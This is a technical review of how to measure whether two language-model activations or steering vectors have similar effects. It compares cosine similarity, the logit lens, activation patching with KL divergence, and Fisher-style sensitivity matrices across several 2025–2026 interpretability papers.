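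$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)v .$$

Such vectors $v_0$ make up the null space of $J(x)$. If $v_0$ is orthogonal to $v$ and ten times as long, $v$ and $v+v_0$ have nearly the same effect on the output for small enough steps, but their cosine similarity is 0.10.

The algebra is right for one prompt, but the matrix changes from prompt to prompt, and the proof treats its null space as fixed. A direction that doesn't affect the output on one prompt may affect it on another. Perhaps no direction is in the null space for every prompt, except the vector of ones in models that use LayerNorm throughout.

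The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal vectors of norm 1 to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness, and found little change in the scores that classifiers gave the text. But they did not rescale the steering vectors to norm 1, so the added vectors may have been tiny compared to them. In an appendix, they added orthogonal vectors as long as the steering vector itself. These moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors in the null space would have left the logits almost unchanged.

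They find reassurance in a second comparison, in which adding an orthogonal vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. But the replacement also removes the steering vector, so we would expect it to cause a larger change. For unrelated directions with equal effects, the ratio of the first change to the second would be $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

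To estimate the size of the null space, they counted the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 directions around their mean, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would seem empty whatever the model did with them. More importantly, a lack of variation doesn't show that a direction has no effect, because the later layers might respond strongly to a change in a direction in which activations never vary on ordinary text.

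### Patches that use a different pathway

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, study what happens when an experimenter moves an activation in such a direction. They call an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the range the network produces naturally.

Even combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$. The result, $(r, r)$, lies outside the disc, $1.41r$ from its centre. In trained models, Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including SAE reconstructions and adding the difference between two mean activations, produced activations that diverged from natural ones.

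An activation's divergence from natural activations is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if later layers use only the sign of some coordinate, changing that coordinate from 3 to 1 doesn't change the output, even if no natural activation has a 1 there alongside the same other coordinates. But a change that doesn't affect the output might still alter a layer in between, which matters to someone who wants to explain that layer.

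Their small constructed network shows how divergence can do harm. It has four inputs and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network classifies an activation as A if any unit is above zero. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Class B has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), for which all three units are zero. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B activation changes the answer to A, so it seems to be a successful steering vector.

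A second version of the network adds a last layer that scores three answers, A, B and C. The score for A is $u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3$, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is $u_3 + c - 1$, where $c$ comes from the context. Ties between A and B go to A.

| Activation | Hidden units | Answer changes from A to C when $c$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First natural A | (0.25, 0, 0) | 1.25 |
| Second natural A | (0, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
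| First B plus the difference | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Second B plus the difference | (0.25, 0, 0) | 1.25 |

The first altered B activation gives the answer A through the third unit, which is zero for every natural activation. At $c = 0.5$, the answer alone doesn't show this. At $c = 1$, the same activation gives C, while both natural A activations still give A. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

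Cosine similarity can't detect the problem either. Both altered activations have a cosine of 0.80 with each natural A activation and are a distance of 0.87 from it, but only one of the two uses the third unit.

Equal outputs on the tested inputs therefore don't prove that two activations, or two steering vectors, have the same function. This also applies to the 800 coding vectors, for which KL was measured at one position in one prompt. These vectors were about three times as long as the original, which makes divergence more likely. The results are good evidence that orthogonal vectors can produce the same kind of answer, but they don't show that the vectors would agree on every prompt.

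### Keeping altered activations close to natural ones

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to penalise divergence. They apply it to distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns a change of coordinates so that an experimenter can patch one variable, such as a number in the prompt, without changing the others. For each patched activation $\hat h$, they average natural activations that have the intended values of all the variables. Calling this average $h^*$, they add a multiple of the following penalty to the training loss:

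$$\tfrac12\|\hat h - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h^*) .$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the patches. They also tested a version restricted to the relevant coordinates, using a small synthetic classifier. This version reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% for both. It also worked better than ordinary DAS when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another.

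The penalty reduces divergence but, as they acknowledge, may still leave unused pathways. It also penalizes harmless and harmful divergence alike. The average can be a poor target. In their constructed network, the average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three hidden units to zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

One of their diagnostic tests has the same problem. They move the altered B activations to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A activations. The answer is then no longer A, and they conclude that divergence had caused the change. But the nearest point is that same average for both altered activations, including the one that used only a unit that natural A activations also use.

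They also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. In the small network, varying $c$ between 0 and 1.25 would expose the dormant change. In a language model, the context is all the other text, and an experimenter can try only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

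## Measuring distance through the rest of the network

Cosine similarity misleads when the remaining layers respond much more to some directions than to others, so the natural remedy is to include those layers in the measurement. This can be done by decoding both activations as if they were final states, running the remaining layers on each, or replacing those layers with a matrix that approximates them near one activation. These methods need very different amounts of compute, and each can fail in a different way.

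### Decoding both activations

The decoding method applies the logit lens to each activation and then computes the KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. With 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, decoding one activation takes about 200 million multiplications, far more than the 4,096 in a dot product but a small fraction of a full run of a model with billions of parameters. For final states the result is exact, because the logit lens applies the same operations to them as the model does.

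Decoding an earlier state leaves out everything the later layers do. In the three-layer network of Hinostroza and colleagues, the activation after layer 2 is (1, 1, 100), and without layer 2 it is (0, 1, 100). Decoding these directly gives answer A probabilities of 0.50 and 0.27, a KL divergence of 0.12 nats. But layer 3 multiplies the first coordinate by 101, so the real probabilities are almost 1 and 0.27, and the KL divergence is 1.31 nats.

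Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared decoding with cosine similarity while looking for a measure of reasoning effort. For every token a model writes, they decode the activation at each layer and compute its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final output distribution. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if this divergence first falls to 0.5 only in about the last 15% of the layers. They sorted a model's answers into five groups by their share of such tokens, and correlated the share with the accuracy of each group. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning setting, they repeated this with two other measures on problems from two mathematics competitions:

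| Measure of distance from the final layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of decoded outputs | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL divergence of decoded outputs | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine distance between activations | 0.633 | 0.172 |

The cosine version does much worse than the Jensen-Shannon version, especially on HMMT, but the comparison is weak evidence. Each correlation is computed from only five points, so it has to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance. The Jensen-Shannon version was also less reliable elsewhere, with correlations that averaged 0.69 but ranged from −0.66 to 0.98 across eight model variants and four tests.

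Chen and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for all three measures, although it is not equally strict for each. Suppose the final output gives one token a probability of 1. An earlier layer's distribution is within 0.5 nats of it in Jensen-Shannon divergence if it gives that token a probability of at least 0.12, but to be that close in KL divergence it must give the token at least 0.61. A cosine distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, which doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Cosine distance might have given a better result with its own threshold.

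They attribute the erratic KL results to the flat distributions of early layers, which they say can make the divergence artificially small. But a near-certain prediction has a very large KL divergence from a flat distribution, $\ln 50{,}000 = 10.8$ nats over 50,000 tokens. The mismatched threshold seems a better explanation. Their study also doesn't test which measure best predicts that two activations have similar effects, because they predict whether an answer is correct.

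### When two features decode alike

Decoding can also make two directions look interchangeable when they are not. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both become active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When decoded, the tokens that each feature promoted most were nearly all words for green, and similar texts activated both features most strongly. But suppressing one feature changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

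The two features connect to different later features. The one that affected the output on the first prompt connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. So the second feature also affects the output, though not on the first prompt.

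To see whether connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

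| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes most when decoded | 0.446 |
| The same texts, plus its later connections | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

Adding decoding to the texts barely improved the ranking, and adding the connections helped somewhat more. Even with all this information, the ranking was only moderately better than guessing. Ten groups is a very small sample, and Anthropic presents the note as preliminary. The note reports no cosine similarities between the features, so "similar-looking" refers only to their texts and tokens.

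### Finishing the run

Patching avoids these problems by running the new activation through the model's real later layers. The distance is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and patched runs. This number is hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports its direction, the positions it covers and a baseline.

Swapping the order of the two distributions can change the KL divergence by a factor of more than two, even in mild cases. If the original output gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the patched output gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.61 nats with the original first and 0.64 nats with the patched output first. Putting the original first is a sensible default because the divergence is then large when the patch nearly rules out a token that was plausible before.

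An experimenter can replace the activation at one token or at every token. When Gurnee replaced one activation instead of every activation in a sequence, all the divergences fell, so figures from the two designs are not comparable. Replacing the activation at a single token in an early layer also leaves the activations at earlier tokens unchanged. Attention can bring the original information back from those tokens, so the KL divergence may be low even when the original and replacement activations hold quite different information.

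A divergence needs a baseline because the same value can be large in one layer and small in another. Patching in an activation from an unrelated text shows how large the divergence can get at that layer. Noise of matched length with the covariance of real activations, as Lee and Heimersheim used, shows how much divergence an ordinary error would cause. A divergence of 0.1 nats is large in a layer where unrelated activations give 0.15 nats, but small where they give 5.

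Comparing many activations this way takes a lot of compute. The 1,024 passages that Mudarisov and colleagues used form 1,047,552 ordered pairs, and each pair needs its own partial run, because putting the first activation into the second text is a different experiment from the reverse. Cosine similarity for all the pairs takes one matrix multiplication. A low patched KL also applies only to the runs tested, since an altered activation may work through a pathway that natural activations don't use.

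### A KL divergence that seems too small

Patching results can also be wrong for mundane reasons. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both partners in research-planning conversations, with characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. For pairs of conversations that differed in one partner's expertise, they added the difference between the two activations to one of the runs. Adding it in the later layers lowered the final activation's cosine similarity with the original to about 0.60 and replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens. Yet the KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences were around $10^{-8}$. Okamoto and Sarti call these divergences "numerically tiny" and leave them out of their results without explaining them.

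The two findings are hard to reconcile. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of $K$ nats means that no token's probability moved by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 0.00007 for $K = 10^{-8}$. Two tokens could then swap ranks only if their probabilities had been within about 0.00014 of each other. Gaps that small are possible if the model was almost certain of its first choice, because the next four tokens would all have tiny probabilities. But the model would have to be that certain in most of the 48 pairs, which seems unlikely for the first word of a reply in a conversation.

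An error in the calculation is more likely. For example, some software by default averages the terms of a KL divergence over the vocabulary instead of summing them, which makes the result over 100,000 times too small when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. It is unknown whether that happened here. The $10^{-8}$ should not count as evidence that the patches left the output unchanged, and the changed tokens suggest that the patches did change it. Running the same code on two distributions small enough to check by hand, such as the pair above with a divergence of 1.61 nats, would help catch such an error.

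### KL divergence, loss and accuracy

Even when the calculation is correct, the answer depends on what one measures at the output. In this table, the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the true next token is A. The loss is $-\ln p_A$.

| Original probabilities | Patched probabilities | KL divergence | Change in loss | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.22 | 0 | A in both |
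| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | 0.0009 | +0.04 | A, then B |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.31 | −0.41 | A in both |

In the first row, the patch shifts probability among the other tokens, and only the KL divergence reflects this. In the second, a tiny change switches the top prediction from a correct answer to a wrong one. The third row has the largest KL divergence, but the patch improves the prediction.

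KL divergence and loss are more closely related than they appear in the table. If we draw the next token from the original output distribution, the expected increase in loss equals the KL divergence with that distribution as the first argument. The two measures therefore tend to give similar results on text like the model's own output, but can differ on text it predicts badly.

Accuracy is suitable for testing whether a model can still do a task, as in the accuracy-based scores for removing layers, but it is a poor measure of whether two activations are interchangeable because it doesn't reflect changes that leave the top prediction the same. KL divergence is usually the best of the three for that purpose.

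### A matrix of sensitivities

For small changes, one can estimate the KL divergence without patching each vector. Suppose we add a small vector $v$ to an activation, and let the logits change from $z$ to $z + \Delta z$. If $p$ is the original output distribution, the softmax formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\Big(\sum_i p_i e^{\Delta z_i}\Big) - \sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i .$$

This is exact. For small $\Delta z$, the first term is approximately the mean of $\Delta z$ plus half its variance, where each token counts in proportion to its probability. The second term subtracts the mean, leaving

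$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z) = \tfrac12\,\Delta z^\top F\,\Delta z, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top .$$

The KL divergence is therefore about half the variance of the changes in the logits. If every logit rises by the same amount, the output probabilities stay the same and the variance is zero. Changing only the logits of tokens with negligible probability also adds little to the variance.

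The remaining step is to find the change in the logits. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Then $\Delta z \approx Jv$, and

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, v^\top G\, v, \qquad G = J^\top F J .$$

$G$ is the sensitivity matrix. The prediction is quadratic in the step, so opposite steps have the same predicted effect. To this order of approximation, the two directions of the KL divergence are also equal. Stretching the activation space changes $G$ in a way that exactly cancels the stretch, so the prediction stays the same, whereas cosines can differ between models with identical outputs.

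The matrix also provides a direct replacement for the cosine of two steering vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\frac{u^\top G v}{\sqrt{(u^\top G u)(v^\top G v)}} .$$

This is the correlation between the logit changes that the two vectors cause, again with each token weighted by its probability. Two orthogonal vectors with proportional effects on the logits have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a score of 1 on this measure. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues leads to a similar correlation for final states, but weights every token equally.

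Calculating $v^\top G v$ for a single vector saves no time. Running the later layers with a tiny step in each direction along $v$ gives an estimate of $Jv$, but this takes as long as patching in the real vector and is less accurate. The matrix $G$ is useful for comparing many directions at the same activation, or for finding the best direction among all of them.

### How many directions matter

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested the approximation in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added 64 isotropic random directions to activations at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and compared the predicted KL divergence at the next token with the measured one. They report close agreement at 60% of the models' depth, but they base this on a plot and give no correlation or typical error. Predicted KL grows with the square of the strength,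 so it varies by a factor of more than 180,000 over this range. Predictions off by a factor of two or three could still look close on that scale.

The test also used only random directions, which mix sensitive and insensitive components. It is therefore less informative about the most sensitive directions, where a step of a given length changes the logits most and the approximation should fail at the shortest step lengths.

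Their other main finding is that few directions matter much. They measured this with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$. If $k$ directions are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect, the ratio is exactly $k$.

| Model | Median effective number of directions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 |
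| Mistral-7B | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 |

These are between 0.7% and 1.2% of the dimensions. The number was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late layers.

As a simplification of Gemma, suppose that 25 of its 3,584 dimensions have sensitivity $\lambda$ and the others have none. A step of length 1 within those 25 dimensions has $v^\top G v = \lambda$. A random step of length 1 has on average 25/3,584 of its squared length in them, so $v^\top G v$ averages about $0.007\lambda$. The first step produces about 140 times the KL divergence that a random step does on average. Yet if both steps are orthogonal to the activation, they result in the same cosine similarity to the original and the same distance from it.

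The directions researchers use in practice have effects much closer to those of random directions than to those of the sensitive dimensions. Shafran and Geva compared the square root of $v^\top G v$, which they call capacity, for different kinds of unit vectors. Differences between the mean activations for texts with and without a concept had 90% more capacity than random directions. The weights of linear classifiers trained to detect the concept had 38% more. Since KL grows with the square of capacity, the mean differences have about 3.6 times the effect of a random direction, far below 140 times. In the simplified Gemma, a direction with that effect would have only about 2.5% of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions.

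When Shafran and Geva restricted the classifiers' weights to 128 sensitive directions, the median steering score rose by at least 17% (in Llama) and as much as 118% (in Gemma). The classifiers' accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of a classifier's direction seems to help detect a concept but do little to produce it. The restricted classifiers often steered only about as well as simple mean differences, so they may not be worth the extra work for steering alone.

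### Large steps

The two-token example from the beginning shows where the approximation breaks down. With two tokens, the predicted KL divergence is $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\delta^2$, where $p$ is the probability of A and $\delta$ is the change in the log odds. The activation $h_1$ has log odds of about 4, so $p = 0.98$ and $p(1-p) = 0.0177$.

| Change in log odds | Predicted KL | Actual KL, towards B | Actual KL, towards A |
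|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00035 | 0.00038 | 0.00033 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 3.86 | 0.13 |

For a change of 0.2, the prediction is within 8% of the actual value. A change of 8 towards B, which is the step from $h_1$ to $h_2$, changes the answer from A to B, and the prediction is nearly seven times too low. A change of 8 towards A raises the already high probability of A, and the prediction is four times too high. The actual effects of these opposite steps differ by a factor of 30, but $v^\top G v$ is the same for both.

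The problem is worst when the model is almost certain. In the three-layer example, the probability of B is about $e^{-100}$ in the full model, so the entries of $F$ and the predicted effect of any step are practically zero. But removing layer 2 causes a KL divergence of 1.31 nats. Activation plateaus cause a similar error, since derivatives on the flat part carry no information about the plateau's edge.

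Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive a radius within which the approximation is guaranteed to be accurate, and check it on small synthetic models. The steps they needed were longer than this radius by median factors of 82 to 1,183. The estimates weren't necessarily wrong by that much, because the guarantee assumes the worst case. But the guarantee doesn't cover the step sizes people use, so the predicted values need checking against real patches.

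### Steering with the matrix

Wang and colleagues use the matrix for a task that needs it, which is finding the steering vector that changes a concept while disturbing the output least. Let $q$ be the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, and suppose we want to raise the score by $\rho$. The vector with the lowest predicted KL divergence is

$$\delta = \frac{\rho\; G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1} q} .$$

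If every direction were equally sensitive, this would be a step along $q$ itself. Otherwise it moves more in the directions where movement has little effect on the output. Take three dimensions with sensitivities of 100, 1 and 0, and let $q = (1, 1, 0)$ and $\rho = 0.1$:

| Step | Rise in the concept's score | Cosine with the best step | Predicted KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.001, 0.099, 0), the best step | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 |
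| (0.05, 0.05, 0), along $q$ | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.126 |
| (0.001, 0.099, 0.097) | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.005 |

The last two steps have the same cosine with the best one, but the first of them disturbs the output 25 times as much as the other. Wang and colleagues prove the general version. If a step differs from the best one by $e$ and changes the concept equally, its extra cost is $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$. They conclude that cosine similarity to the best direction is "the wrong diagnostic". (They nevertheless report cosines of 0.997 or more as evidence that their direction stays close to the true optimum in the synthetic models.)

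Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". For each method, they steered until the new form reached a set share of the two forms' combined probability, then measured the KL divergence over all other tokens. The cleanest comparison is with the same procedure without the matrix, which steps along $q$. Its divergence was higher than FishBack's by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. For five existing steering methods, the median factors ranged from 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 and from 1.8 to 3.6 in the larger models.

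The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through these models, the advantage nearly vanished, and only 3 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant. The figures also include only cases in which both methods reached the target. In Qwen, the version without the matrix reached 23% to 36% of its targets, while FishBack reached 68% to 75%.

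Wang and colleagues have proved that the matrix gives the step with the smallest predicted KL divergence, and they argue that testing more concepts therefore could not weaken their result. But the proof doesn't establish how much of the reduction remains at realistic step sizes. Experiments have to measure that, and verb forms are an unusually convenient case because a few known tokens express the whole concept.

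The method also requires a lot of computation. The matrix can be calculated exactly for GPT-2 small, but an 8-billion-parameter model would need thousands of derivative calculations at every step. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the 50 most sensitive directions, using only the 1,000 most probable tokens. This takes 280 partial forward passes and 140 backward ones for each text before steering begins. A mean difference takes one subtraction once the activations are available, and the same vector can be used for every text.

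### Other contexts and later tokens

The matrix has to be recomputed for each text because both $J$ and $p$ change, and even the number of sensitive directions can change. Within the 50 directions they kept, Wang and colleagues found median effective numbers of only 3 to 6 in the larger models, well below the 23 to 47 that Shafran and Geva found. Their formula differs, but it never gives a lower value than the participation ratio for the same eigenvalues, so the choice of texts probably explains more of the gap. Wang and colleagues kept only texts after which the three most probable tokens were all verb forms with a combined probability of at least 70%. If only three tokens are plausible, at most two directions can change their relative odds.

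Shafran and Geva measured how much the best direction for a concept depends on the context. They used the matrix to find the direction that most promotes the concept's tokens after one text, then tested it after another. In early layers it achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction, and in later layers at most 40%. The best directions for the same concept in different texts were also nearly orthogonal in early layers, and their average cosine stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, so the low cosine alone would prove little, but the transfer test shows that these directions have different effects.

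The test may exaggerate the dependence on context, because each direction was fitted to only one text. The improved classifiers are evidence that different contexts share part of the subspace. Their 128 directions came from averaging $G$ over many texts, and a subspace that was entirely different for each text would have averaged out.

Changing one activation also affects the predictions for later tokens, through attention. Shafran and Geva give the example "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". For each token, they calculated how much a step along a direction for green would raise the probability of "green" at the end. The last position was the most sensitive to changes in general, but a step at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, would raise that probability 3.2 times as much as a step at the last position, because it changed the final logits in a way that favoured "green"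 much more specifically. A KL divergence measured only at the word "green" would cover only the prediction of the full stop after it and miss this effect.

To include later tokens, one can add up the KL divergences at each position of a fixed text. If the text is a sample from the original model, the expected value of this sum is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole continuations. The sensitivity matrices for the separate positions add up in the same way. Shafran and Geva stopped after nine positions because the effect had levelled off by then for most concepts. Letting each model write its own continuation is less suitable, because once the two texts differ by a word, the later predictions follow different prompts and the divergence no longer measures only the effect of the patch.
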